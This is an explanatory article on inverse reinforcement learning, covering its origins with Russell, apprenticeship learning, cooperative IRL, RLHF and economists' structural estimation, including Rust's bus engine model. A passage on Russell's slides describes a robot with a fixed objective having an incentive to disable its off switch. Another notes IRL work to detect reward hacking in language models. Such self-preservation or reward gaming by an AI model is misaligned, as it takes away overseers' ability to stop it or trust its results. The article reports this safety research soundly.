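# Inverse reinforcement learning since Russell (1998): its goals, its assumptions and its relation to structural estimation in economics

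## What does it mean to infer a reward from a sequence of decisions?

In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an analyst watches a person, an animal or a machine make decisions over time, assumes that the decisions serve some goal, and infers a reward function that represents that goal. The name comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. IRL is the inverse because it starts from the behaviour and works back to the reward. The computer scientist Stuart Russell posed it as a machine-learning problem in 1998. Economists had been doing something very similar since the 1980s as part of structural estimation, in which they estimate the preferences and beliefs that generate economic behaviour instead of only summarising the behaviour.

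Inferring a reward starts with ordinary records of decisions. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, mentions a labour economist who watches workers choose between job offers, a marketing analyst with customers' coupon and purchase histories, a health economist who sees which treatments doctors choose, and an engineer who watches expert pilots fly a helicopter. Each has a log of situations, actions and what came next, but the log does not record the reward.

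### Markov decision processes

Both fields usually describe such decisions with the same model, a Markov decision process (MDP). In each period the decision maker is in some state $s$ and picks an action $a$. The action yields a reward $r(s,a)$, which economists call utility or flow payoff, and leads to a next state $s'$ with transition probability $p(s'\mid s,a)$. A discount factor $\beta$ between 0 and 1 gives later rewards less weight. With $\beta = 0.9$, a reward of 1 ten periods away is worth about 0.35 today.

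The Markov assumption is that the probability of the next state depends only on the present state and action. This still allows the past to matter, because the modeller can include any relevant history in the state. Bellman's (1957) example in *A Markovian Decision Process* is a factory machine that can fail in several ways. The state is the number of items the machine has produced since each possible source of failure was last inspected.

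A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. (Economists more often use the word for taxes and regulations, which are public policies and a different thing.) The decision maker wants the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. Write $V(s)$ for that highest sum, starting from state $s$; this is the value of the state. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected sum from taking action $a$ now, whatever it is, and choosing well ever after:

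$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

The Bellman equation ties the two together:

$$V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s') \Big]$$

In words, a state is worth the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted average worth of the states to which that action leads. This equation determines $V$ even though $V$ appears on both sides, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey of the two fields by two economists, explains why. Putting any two guesses at $V$ into the right-hand side gives results that are at most $\beta$ times as far apart as the guesses were. Repeating the step therefore moves every starting guess towards the same $V$, though slowly when $\beta$ is close to 1.

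An optimal policy normally picks one action in each state. Tossing a coin between two actions is worth the average of their values, which cannot exceed the larger value. So randomising never helps, and it hurts unless the two actions tie exactly. Ties can happen, but a small change to a reward or a probability will usually break them. Real people in the same recorded state do behave differently from one another, so both fields use a softmax rule, under which better actions are more probable but not certain.

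### A machine that is new or worn

One can solve a small version of Bellman's factory problem by hand. A machine is either new or worn, and in each period its owner keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a new machine costs nothing, and it becomes worn by the next period with probability 0.5. Keeping a worn machine costs 2, and it stays worn. Replacing a machine costs 3 and gives the owner a new one in the next period. Costs are negative rewards, and the discount factor is 0.9.

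Start with an owner who never replaces anything. A worn machine then costs 2 in every period for ever, which is worth $-2/(1-0.9) = -20$. A new machine, which will wear out sooner or later, is worth about −16.36. Can the owner do better? Replacing a worn machine just once, and then going back to the old habit, gives $-3 + 0.9 \times (-16.36)$, or about −17.73. That beats −20, so the better candidate is to keep the machine when it is new and replace it when it is worn. The values of this policy satisfy

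$$V(\text{new}) = 0.9\,[\,0.5\,V(\text{new}) + 0.5\,V(\text{worn})\,], \qquad V(\text{worn}) = -3 + 0.9\,V(\text{new})$$

Substituting the second equation into the first gives $0.145\,V(\text{new}) = -1.35$, so a new machine is worth about −9.31 and a worn one about −11.38. Comparing the action values shows whether any further change would help.

| State | Action | Reward now | Next state | Action value |
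|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Keep | 0 | New or worn, 0.5 each | −9.31 |
| New | Replace | −3 | New | −11.38 |
| Worn | Keep | −2 | Worn | −12.24 |
| Worn | Replace | −3 | New | −11.38 |

Keeping wins in the new state and replacing wins in the worn state, so the Bellman equation holds and the policy is optimal. (Valuing a policy, improving it and stopping when nothing changes is a general method, known as policy iteration.)

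An owner who considered only the current period would keep a worn machine, because keeping it costs 2 and replacing it costs 3. Replacement is better only if the owner gives enough weight to later costs, which here means a discount factor above 0.4. At exactly 0.4 the two actions tie, and below it the best policy is never to replace. The owner's action therefore depends on the rewards, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and an analyst who sees only the action has to separate their effects.

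### The same problem with the rewards missing

Now suppose that the analyst has only the owner's log, which continues for years in this form: new, keep; new, keep; worn, replace; new, keep. The price of a replacement may be on an invoice, but the cost of a worn machine in spoiled output and lost customers probably is not.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, give the standard formal statement of the task. Given an expert's policy and an MDP without its reward function, the task is to find a reward function that makes the policy optimal. As above, this means that in every state the expert's action must have an action value at least as high as that of any other available action.

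If the analyst knows that a new machine costs nothing to run and a worn one costs 2 a period, the analyst can infer from the log that a replacement costs no more than about 5.27. At any higher price, the owner would do better to keep the worn machine. A replacement cost of 1 or 5 would fit the log just as well as the true cost of 3. Whether decisions can ever identify a single reward is a separate question.

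That conclusion depends on two things besides the log. The first is the assumption that the owner optimises. An owner who replaces worn machines because the manual requires it would leave the same log, and the figure of 5.27 would then mean nothing. The second is the set of transition probabilities. The analyst can estimate some of these from the log, such as the rate at which new machines wear, but this owner never keeps a worn machine, so the log has no data on what happens to a worn machine that is kept. Those probabilities have to come from engineering knowledge or another assumption.

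### Copying the behaviour or explaining it

A much simpler way to use the log is to count what the owner did in each state and predict more of the same. Machine-learning researchers call this imitation learning. Its simplest form, behavioural cloning, fits a rule from states to actions. The counterpart in economics is reduced-form estimation, which only summarises how behaviour varies with circumstances. Rawat and Rust draw this parallel and point out that neither method requires the decision maker to be rational. This is a serious advantage when the owner decides badly, because imitation still describes the behaviour accurately, while inferring a reward produces a set of costs under which the bad decisions would have been right.

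The terminology is not settled. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, treats IRL as a subcategory of imitation learning, and Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, call it one of several ways to imitate. They classify it this way because a program can compute a policy from the inferred reward. Abbeel and Ng (2004) did this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They proved that their algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's, judged by the expert's own unknown reward, but noted that it may never recover that reward. An incorrect reward did no harm for their purposes as long as the policy performed well, but it would be a failure for an economist who wants to know what people prefer.

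Knowing the reward adds little to copying the owner's decisions while conditions stay the same, but it helps predict what the owner will do when they change. Suppose the quality of replacement machines collapses, so that a replacement leaves the owner with a new machine only one time in four and with a worn one otherwise. Someone who only copies the owner's past decisions still predicts that the owner will replace worn machines. An analyst who knows the costs can solve the Bellman equation again with the new probabilities. Starting from a worn machine, replacing whenever the machine is worn is now worth −21.29 and never replacing is worth −20, so the analyst predicts that the owner will stop replacing machines.

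*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) measures transfer by a shortfall of this kind. It takes the value of the best policy under the new transition probabilities and subtracts the value, under the same probabilities, of the policy computed from the inferred reward. Both values are calculated with the expert's true reward. In the machine example, starting from the worn state, the copied policy has a shortfall of 1.29 and a policy computed from the true costs has none.

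Arora and Doshi, following Russell, make the stronger claim that even slight changes in the environment, such as a different amount of noise in the transitions, are likely to make a learned policy unusable, while the reward carries over. Judging by the machine example, this seems too strong as a general rule. Keeping a new machine and replacing a worn one remains the best policy whatever the probability, from 0 to 1, that a new machine wears out. A policy that chooses among a few actions can stay right over a wide range of conditions and then suddenly become wrong. An analyst who has the reward can tell a harmless change, such as a different wear rate, from one that makes the policy wrong, such as a change in the quality of replacements, but someone who has only copied the policy can't.

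A reward also lets us calculate how much better or worse off a change leaves the decision maker. If a tax doubled the price of a replacement to 6, the owner would stop replacing the machine, and the value of having a worn one would drop from −11.38 to −20. A reduced-form study of earlier tax changes, if there had been any, might have predicted that the owner would stop replacing, but it could not have produced the drop in value.

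Rawat and Rust give a real example of this, the Danish tax on new cars. The tax has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so there is almost no basis in past data for predicting the effect of a cut. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, including Rust, estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the high tax, then solved the model again under other rates. They found that Denmark could make most citizens better off, collect more revenue and emit less carbon dioxide by lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol. These results are computed from a model, and their reliability depends on the estimated preferences. Rawat and Rust grant that reduced-form methods can also make some predictions of this sort, with fewer assumptions, where a public policy has varied enough in the past.

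In larger problems a reward can also be far more compact than a policy. The machine is too small to show this, since it has four rewards and only two actions to copy. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) uses driving as an example, contrasting a robot that copies an expert's turns with one that learns to prefer roads with higher speed limits or fewer stop signs. If the second robot has a map, it can apply that preference in a town where the expert never drove and a list of the expert's turns would be useless.

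That condition applies generally. To predict what the owner will do with unreliable replacements, the analyst must know how unreliable they are and must have inferred the costs correctly. Rawat and Rust give the example of an autonomous car. If the analyst infers its reward from city driving without separating what drivers want from how city traffic moves, the car may do well in the city but fail on country roads, much like a car that only copied city drivers.

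## What problem did Russell pose in 1998, and what has it been used for since?

Russell posed the problem in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments* (1998), a three-page extended abstract for a conference on computational learning theory. In the definition that Choi and Kim quote, the analyst must determine the reward function that a decision maker is optimising. The analyst has measurements of the decision maker's behaviour over time in a variety of circumstances, measurements of its sensory inputs, and a model of the physical environment, including the decision maker's body.

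Observing behavior in varied circumstances helps because a choice that fits many reward functions in one setting may fit fewer in another. In the machine example, where new machines wear out half the time, an owner who replaces worn ones could face any replacement cost up to about 5.27. If the same owner still replaced them in a factory where every new machine wears out within one period, the cost could be no more than 3.80. The model of the environment supplies the transition probabilities. It should include the agent's body, because the body determines which movements are possible and what they lead to.

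The analyst needs the record of sensory inputs to separate what the decision maker wants from what it knows. Suppose the owner cannot see wear and has to judge it from the noise the machine makes. If the owner keeps a worn machine because it sounds fine, an analyst who knows its true condition but not how it sounded would think the owner doesn't mind wear. Most early IRL algorithms left out sensory inputs because they assumed an MDP in which the decision maker sees the true state. Choi and Kim included them by using a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the decision maker gets only noisy observations and acts on the probabilities it assigns to the possible states.

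### What Russell drew on

Russell's 23 references come from several fields and include studies of how bees forage, how birds learn to sing and how horses move. One of the two papers on horses concerns the energetics of their gaits, and the other a mechanical trigger for the change from trot to gallop. Together they raise the question of whether a horse breaks into a gallop to save energy or to spare its legs, and IRL tries to answer questions of this sort.

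The list also includes Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa's *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a book on trading several aims against one another, and two works by economists. In 1978 Thomas Sargent estimated the demand for labour under rational expectations, the assumption that decision makers' beliefs equal the true probabilities. In 1994 John Rust asked whether people obey Bellman's principle of optimality. So Russell knew that economists were working on a similar problem. Others later overlooked this connection. In 2011, for example, Choi and Kim named economics among the fields that generally take the reward as fixed and known, although neither Sargent nor Rust treated it that way.

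The list omits a forerunner from control theory, Kalman's *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964). Kalman started from a control law, which is a policy for steering a machine, and looked for all the performance indices that would make it optimal. A performance index is a total loss to minimise, in effect a reward with the sign reversed. He fully analysed a narrow case, with a single control, linear dynamics that do not change over time, a linear control law and quadratic losses.

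A pole that tips over unless something pushes it back gives a simple example of such an answer. Let $x$ be the pole's tilt and $u$ the push, with $dx/dt = x + u$. The controller follows the rule $u = -kx$, and the loss at each moment is $qx^2 + u^2$, where $q$ is the importance of tilt relative to effort. The best rule has $k = 1 + \sqrt{1+q}$, so a controller with $k = 3$ behaves as if $q$ were 3. A controller with $k = 1.5$ also brings the pole upright, but no positive $q$ makes that rule optimal, so the analyst can conclude that it is not minimising a loss of this form. Other engineers soon applied the same method to people operating manual controls. They assumed that the operator's control was optimal and tried to compute which loss it minimised.

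### From finding the reward to matching the expert

Andrew Ng and Russell presented some of the field's first algorithms in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and named two uses for them. The first was to find out what reward a natural system is optimising. Slides for a McGill University course (2024) give foraging bees and singing birds as examples. The second was apprenticeship learning, in which a machine learns a skill by watching an expert.

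A biologist who studies bees wants to know the reward itself, while an engineer needs a reward only because the standard algorithms require one. Writing one by hand is hard. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but could not say exactly how to weigh following distance, speed, choice of lane and other factors. They report that in practice engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right. Choi and Kim describe the same task in designing spoken dialogue systems, where the reward has to balance successful conversations against failed ones and against the effort of gathering more information from the caller.

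Ng and Russell found that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. Abbeel and Ng did not need to know which one the expert had, because they wanted only a policy about as good as the expert's.

Their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the analyst can list in advance, $r(s) = w \cdot \phi(s)$. Here $\phi(s)$ contains the features of a state, each between 0 and 1, and $w$ contains their unknown weights. For a driver, the features might include being in the right-hand lane or having just hit another car. Because the weights are constant, they come out of the sum of discounted rewards:

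$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \beta^t r(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \beta^t \phi(s_t)\Big] = w \cdot \mu(\pi)$$

The vector $\mu(\pi)$ holds the expected discounted total of each feature under the policy $\pi$. These totals, called feature expectations, do not depend on the weights, so the analyst can estimate the expert's totals by averaging over demonstrations.

In the machine example, the features have to describe actions as well as states, and two are enough: keeping a worn machine and replacing a machine. Starting from a worn machine, an owner who replaces worn machines has discounted totals of 0 and 3.79 for these features. If each replacement costs 3, this policy is worth −11.38, as before, and so is any other policy with the same two totals. If each replacement costs 5, all these policies are worth −18.97. The analyst can be sure they are equally good without knowing the cost.

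An approximate match gives an approximate guarantee. Abbeel and Ng scale the reward so that the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, which also keeps the length of $w$ to at most 1. If the learned policy $\tilde\pi$ has feature expectations within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the expert's, then

$$\big|\,w\cdot\mu(\tilde\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)\,\big| \;\le\; \|w\|_2\,\|\mu(\tilde\pi)-\mu(\pi_E)\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon$$

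This holds for every permitted set of weights, including the true one. It also holds if the expert is not optimal, but the program will then drive only about as well as the expert.

To find such a policy, the algorithm starts with an arbitrary one. It finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the best policy for those weights, and adds it to a collection. It stops when no weights give the expert a margin of more than $\varepsilon$. The designer can inspect the collection and choose a policy, or have the machine pick one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features close to the expert's.

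A program can meet the guarantee's requirement by mixing policies at random, even if none of its journeys resembles the expert's. Suppose the only features are lanes, and an expert spends half of every journey in the left lane and half in the right. A program that tosses a coin before setting off and then stays in one lane has nearly the same feature expectations, and it is equally good if lanes are all that matter. If the expert also cares about something the features leave out, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the reward they miss.

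Abbeel and Ng also proved how many demonstrations are enough. The number depends on how many features there are, not how many states, which is a great advantage in large problems. But the bound is very cautious. With 15 features, it gives about 19,000 demonstrations as enough to ensure, with 95 per cent confidence, a shortfall of at most a tenth of the largest possible total reward.

Their experiments needed far fewer. One used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 regions of which only a few carried a reward, and moves went astray 30 per cent of the time. The algorithm came close to the expert's performance with a small fraction of the demonstrations that direct copying needed, since copying has no examples to follow in squares the expert never visited. In the other experiment, one of the two researchers drove on a simulated motorway for two minutes in each of five styles, including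 a "nice" style that avoided collisions and a "nasty" one that sought them. The algorithm gave collisions a weight of −0.077 for the nice driver and +0.234 for the nasty one, and the learned policies looked like the originals.

The driving experiment was more a demonstration than a test, because there was no true reward to score the driving against and the researchers picked each policy by inspection after 30 rounds. The programs also did not always match the drivers closely. The nasty driver was in the middle lane 47 per cent of the time, and the program that imitated it only 32 per cent. A fifth driver kept to the middle lane and ignored all other cars, yet the algorithm assigned a slightly positive weight to hitting them. This weight wrongly describes what the driver wanted, but the program still stayed in the middle lane.

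Much of the later work followed the engineering aim. In the best-known early case in Arora and Doshi's survey, researchers inferred an expert pilot's preferences over 24 features, then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the inferred reward until it could fly advanced manoeuvres. Other projects used IRL to predict people's behaviour, such as which route a taxi driver would take, where pedestrians would walk, or how guards would patrol a perimeter. Prediction partly returns to the scientific aim, because a policy that performs as well as the taxi driver's may still take different streets and so fail to predict the route.

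### Learning what people want

In the 2010s Russell gave IRL a much larger purpose because he worried about machines that pursue the wrong objective very capably. He saw no clear way to write down an objective that would rule out unacceptable decisions, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). Ordinary reinforcement learning did not solve the problem, because someone would still have to define when the machine receives a reward.

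A year later, in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell named IRL as one way a machine could get an approximation of human values. A domestic robot that sees its owner get up, grind beans and fiddle with steam and hot milk should work out that coffee is part of what the owner values in the morning. Books, films and the web would supply far more evidence, including what people think of one another's conduct. In an essay for Edge he made the same proposal and noted that IRL is related to the structural estimation of MDPs in economics. He did not expect it to be easy, since people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed.

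Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts how far this can go. She argues that machines would first have to grasp humanlike concepts, and that ideas such as kindness are much more complex and context-dependent than what IRL has handled. Abbeel and Ng's method needs a list of features. They could list 15 for a motorway, but nobody has such a list for kindness. Later methods replace the list with a neural network, but they still need data in which kindness makes a difference.

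In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, identified two flaws in the plan of watching people, inferring their reward and acting on it. First, a robot that adopted the reward of a coffee-loving owner would want coffee for itself. They fixed this by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximising the human's reward, which it has to learn. Second, IRL assumes that the expert performs the task efficiently, as if nobody were watching, and this is a poor way to teach. Someone teaching a learner to make coffee does better to explain the steps, show where the spare beans are and let the learner try.

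So they recast the problem as a game between a human and a robot. Both act, see the state and each other's actions, and receive the same reward. That reward depends on a parameter $\theta$ that only the human knows, and the robot starts with a probability distribution over the possible values of $\theta$. Teaching and asking questions can be worthwhile because they raise the players' shared reward, even though neither is written into the rules.

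One of their examples involves paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ and a staple $1-\theta$, with $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The human goes first and makes two items in any combination. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the robot initially considers all values of $\theta$ equally likely and the true value is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot running ordinary IRL would conclude only that $\theta$ is above 0.5, estimate it as 0.75, the average of the remaining values, and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot infers that the two are about equally good and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the human's items are worth 0.04 less but the robot's are worth 3.2 more.

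Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that expert demonstration is not, in general, part of the best pair of policies for human and robot, even when the robot expects it. They found the same in a simulated navigation task. An expert's path went straight to the highest reward, so the robot learned little beyond that reward's location. A path designed to teach passed through several areas of high reward, and the robot learned more about the rewards overall. Designers should therefore expect users to depart from optimal behaviour when they know that a machine is learning from them. This matters less for the taxi drivers, who presumably were not trying to teach.

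Solving the game takes a lot of computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that it reduces to a POMDP in which the robot has to remember only the state of the world and its current beliefs about $\theta$, but a plan for even one step has to specify what the human would do under every possible $\theta$. With three human actions and ten possible values of $\theta$, there are 59,049 combinations. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) removed this exponential growth without losing the optimal solution by using the fact that the human knows everything relevant. Their version also allows for a human who is not fully rational. In the larger problems they could then solve, the human still taught the robot, and the robot earned more reward for the human by treating the human's actions as lessons.

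In slides for a talk called *AI: The Story So Far*, Russell also used the robot's uncertainty in an argument about off switches. A robot with a fixed objective has an incentive to disable its off switch, since it can't achieve that objective once it is off. If the robot is unsure of the human's objective and expects the human to switch it off only when that serves the objective, it does better to leave the switch alone. The argument relies on people using the switch well, though later in the slides Russell calls humans irrational and inconsistent.

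### Comparisons and language models

Demonstrations are of little use when people can recognise a good result but can't easily produce one. A person can say which of two attempts at a backflip was better without being able to do either. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to train large language models, relies on such comparisons. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Developers first fine-tune the model to follow instructions. They then collect human judgements of which of two responses, $y$ or $y'$, to a prompt $x$ is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. The standard assumption is

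$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-[\,r(x,y)-r(x,y')\,]}}$$

so that a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73 per cent of the time. Training adjusts $r$ to make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to earn a high reward, and developers can repeat the cycle with new responses and new judgements.

Researchers differ on whether RLHF counts as IRL. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, review the training of language models in terms of IRL, and stress that developers have to build the reward from human data. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) distinguishes RLHF from IRL because IRL learns from demonstrations and RLHF from preferences. Russell's definition supports this distinction,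 since someone who compares two finished answers is not acting over time in an environment, and the analyst needs no transition probabilities to interpret the choice. But the analyst still infers an unobserved reward from choices, and has to assume that people are more likely to choose the better option.

Some recent work returns to demonstrations. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) learns an explicit reward for a language model from human examples, without comparisons. *rePIRL* (2026) uses an expert's worked solutions to infer a reward for the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. In *GRACE* (2025), Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues instead use a language model to infer rewards from an expert's behaviour. The model proposes reward functions as computer code, which people can read and check, and an evolutionary search keeps and modifies the ones that best explain the behaviour.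 In tests that included simulated robots and tasks on Android phones, the inferred rewards were accurate and produced strong policies.

Other researchers use IRL to find out what objective a trained language model has learned. *IR$^3$* (2026) reconstructs the objective that a model acquired through RLHF and breaks it into parts to look for signs of reward hacking, where a model scores well in ways its developers did not intend. This is much closer to studying bees than to training helicopters, because the inferred reward is itself the result. Unlike biologists, developers can compare the reward they infer from behaviour with the reward model they used in training.

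## What had economists been estimating, and is it the same problem?

One of the main uses of structural estimation is to predict the effects of untried public policies, such as a cut in Denmark's tax on new cars.

### Why old behaviour is a poor guide to a new public policy

Robert Lucas made the classic case for this approach in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), which criticised the large statistical models that economists were using to advise governments. Modellers fitted equations for consumption, investment, wages and prices to past data, then simulated different public policies without changing the equations. Lucas objected that the equations summarise people's decisions, and that people who look ahead base their decisions partly on what they expect. A public policy that changes what they should expect will therefore change the equations too.

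In MDP terms, the measure changes the transition probabilities, so the best policy changes even if the reward does not. The same thing happened when replacement machines became unreliable, which left someone who had only copied the machine owner's habits with an outdated policy.

One of Lucas's examples is the investment tax credit, which refunds part of the price of new equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by treating each one as permanent. But governments used them to fight recessions, so firms had good reason to expect a credit to end soon and to buy equipment while it lasted. Let $i$ be the interest rate, $d$ the share of equipment that wears out each year, $q$ the chance that a credit starts next year if there is none now, and $p$ the chance that an existing credit continues. In Lucas's model, the rise in the capital that firms want when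 a credit comes in is proportional to

$$1 + i + (q-p)(1-d)$$

Lucas used $i = 0.14$ and $d = 0.15$. If firms never expect a credit but believe it is permanent once it arrives ($q=0$, $p=1$), the expression equals 0.29. If credits last one year and the gaps between them average five years ($q=0.2$, $p=0$), it equals 1.31, about 4.5 times as much. Lucas assumed that firms adjust fully within a year and granted that slower adjustment would probably reduce the ratio. Even so, the standard forecast could be several times too small.

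His best-known target was the belief that a government could permanently raise output and employment by accepting more inflation. In his model, suppliers see the price of their own goods but not the general price level, so they mistake some general inflation for higher demand for what they sell, and produce more. Data from a period of steady inflation policy will therefore show output rising with inflation. But if the government permanently raises inflation, suppliers come to expect it and output returns to its normal path.

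Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over a few quarters, partly because forecasters kept correcting them. He thought that better models would still fail to predict the response to some policies, because people have to understand a new rule before an economist can work out how they will adapt to it. The structural approach also works only if the reward stays the same. A campaign that made drivers feel guilty about driving would change their reward, and estimates from before the campaign would not reflect the change.

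### Sargent's firms

*Estimation of Dynamic Labor Demand Schedules Under Rational Expectations* (Sargent, 1978) gave an early estimate of a forward-looking decision rule for how much labour firms employ.

A simplified version shows what rational expectations add. Suppose that changing the size of the workforce is costly, so a firm's employment depends on the wages it expects in later years as well as this year's, with weights that halve each year. If a fraction $\rho$ of any unusual wage rise persists into the next year, the firm's response to a rise is proportional to $1/(1-0.5\rho)$. This factor is 1.82 when $\rho$ is 0.9 and 1.11 when $\rho$ is 0.2, so a firm with the same adjustment costs cuts employment about 64 per cent more when wage rises are more persistent.

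An analyst can estimate $\rho$ from wages alone. If the firm's expectations are correct, its employment must respond to wages by an amount consistent with that estimate, and the analyst can check whether it does. Sargent imposed restrictions like this on a statistical model of regular employment, overtime and the real wage. He estimated the model by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the data most probable, and tested it.

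### Harold Zurcher's bus engines

Sargent's firms chose a quantity of labour, but in the 1980s several economists began to estimate models in which a forward-looking decision maker picks from a short list of actions. The best known of these models is in Rust's *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (1987), which studies the machine owner's problem with real data. The decision maker was Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and had more than 20 years' experience there. Every month he had to decide, for each bus, whether to keep the engine or replace it with a rebuilt one.

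Zurcher gave Rust maintenance records for 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985. Rust used the newest 104 for his main analysis because he had replacement costs for them and the buses within each group covered similar distances. That left 8,156 monthly decisions, only 60 of them replacements.

The state is the number of miles since the last replacement, in 90 bands of 5,000 miles. In a typical month a bus bought in 1975 stayed in the same band 39 per cent of the time, moved up one band 60 per cent of the time and moved up two 1 per cent of the time. A replacement resets the mileage to zero. If $x$ is the mileage band, $c(x)$ the monthly running cost and $RC$ the cost of a replacement, the rewards are

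$$r(x,\text{keep}) = -c(x), \qquad r(x,\text{replace}) = -RC - c(0)$$

Running costs include maintenance, fuel, insurance and what Zurcher thought the company lost in customer goodwill when a bus broke down. Rust had no records of monthly maintenance costs or breakdowns, so he could estimate only the total. He also set $c(0)$ to zero, since a cost that is the same at every mileage doesn't affect the decision.

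If the model contained nothing else, Zurcher would replace every engine at the same mileage. He actually replaced them at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300. Rust therefore added a preference shock to each action to represent information that Zurcher had but the records lacked, such as a driver's report that a bus was running smoothly or a shortage of free service bays. With a convenient distribution for these shocks, the probability of replacement follows the softmax rule.

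### The nested fixed point algorithm

Rust wanted the costs that make Zurcher's recorded decisions most probable. No simple formula leads from the costs to those probabilities, because what Zurcher does today depends on the value of everything he might do later. So the algorithm solves the whole decision problem again for every guess at the costs:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the distances that the buses travel each month.
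2. Guess the replacement cost and the rate at which running costs rise with mileage.
3. Solve the Bellman equation for those costs, with the shocks included, to get the action values of keeping and replacing at each mileage.
4. Convert the action values into choice probabilities with the softmax rule.
5. Multiply together the probabilities of all the decisions that Zurcher made.
6. Change the guess in a direction that raises this product, go back to step 3, and stop when no change raises it further.

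The solution of the Bellman equation is a fixed point, since putting the right values into the equation returns the same values. This inner calculation is nested inside an outer search over the costs, and hence the name. In symbols, the outer search maximises the likelihood

$$L(\theta) = \prod_{i}\prod_{t} \pi_\theta(a_{it}\mid s_{it})\; p(s_{it}\mid s_{i,t-1},a_{i,t-1})$$

where $i$ is a bus, $t$ a month, $\theta$ the unknown costs and $\pi_\theta$ the choice probabilities that follow from them. The second factor does not depend on the costs, and this is why Rust could estimate the transition probabilities first. He finished by estimating everything together, which hardly changed the results.

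The machine example can be worked by hand. Suppose the owner's rewards now include preference shocks with a noise scale of 1, and the analyst knows everything except the replacement cost. Over 100 logged periods, the owner replaced the machine in 3 of the 50 periods when it was new and 26 of the 50 when it was worn. The table gives the results for three guesses at the replacement cost. The last column is the log-likelihood, leaving out the transition probabilities.

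| Guess at replacement cost | Probability of replacing a new machine | Probability of replacing a worn machine | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.66 | −48.7 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.53 | −46.0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.38 | −48.9 |

A replacement cost of 4 makes the log more than 14 times as probable as a cost of 3 or 5 does. A computer would then try values close to 4.

With Rust's monthly discount factor of 0.9999, repeating the Bellman step would take a very long time to converge, so he used a version of Newton's method that needed two iterations, or about a minute on an IBM PC. Each evaluation of the likelihood and its derivatives took about four minutes. Students now write the algorithm as a short program in *Rust (1987) Part 1*, a set of online teaching notes, and get nearly the same cost estimates as Rust from the pooled data. The notes also use "inverse reinforcement learning model"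 as another name for a dynamic discrete choice model. Rust's method becomes impractical when there are very many states, and economists and inverse reinforcement learning researchers have since developed faster ones.

### What Rust found

Rust tried several shapes for the running-cost curve, and statistical tests could not rule any of them out. They fitted about equally well because their predictions differed mostly for engines past 300,000 miles, and few engines got that far. With a cubic curve, the probability of replacement rose sharply after 300,000 miles, and with a quadratic one it eventually fell. Rust asked Zurcher which probability curve looked most like his own behaviour. Zurcher chose the ones based on linear and square-root costs, in which the probability levels off at 7 or 8 per cent a month. Because Rust used this answer to choose his model, Zurcher's agreement is not an independent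 test of it. Most analysts, including anyone studying bees, can't ask their subjects such a question.

The estimates are in units of the preference shocks. For the 1975 buses, the linear model gives a replacement cost of 10.08 and a rise in monthly running costs of 0.0023 for every 5,000 miles. In Zurcher's accounts, a replacement cost $7,513, so one unit is worth about $746 and monthly running costs rise by about $1.70 for every 5,000 miles. For the newer buses, Rust reports a rise of $3.75 (his table implies about $3.90). Rust therefore took the dollar cost of an engine from the accounts, rather than inferring it from Zurcher's behaviour, and used it to put a dollar figure on the running costs, which he could not observe.

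These figures could explain why Zurcher replaced the engines on its newer buses 57,600 miles earlier on average, even though each replacement cost about 25 per cent more. Earlier replacement makes sense if the newer buses' running costs rose more than twice as fast. This explanation would be more convincing if it could be checked against maintenance bills, because the model had few other ways to explain early replacement.

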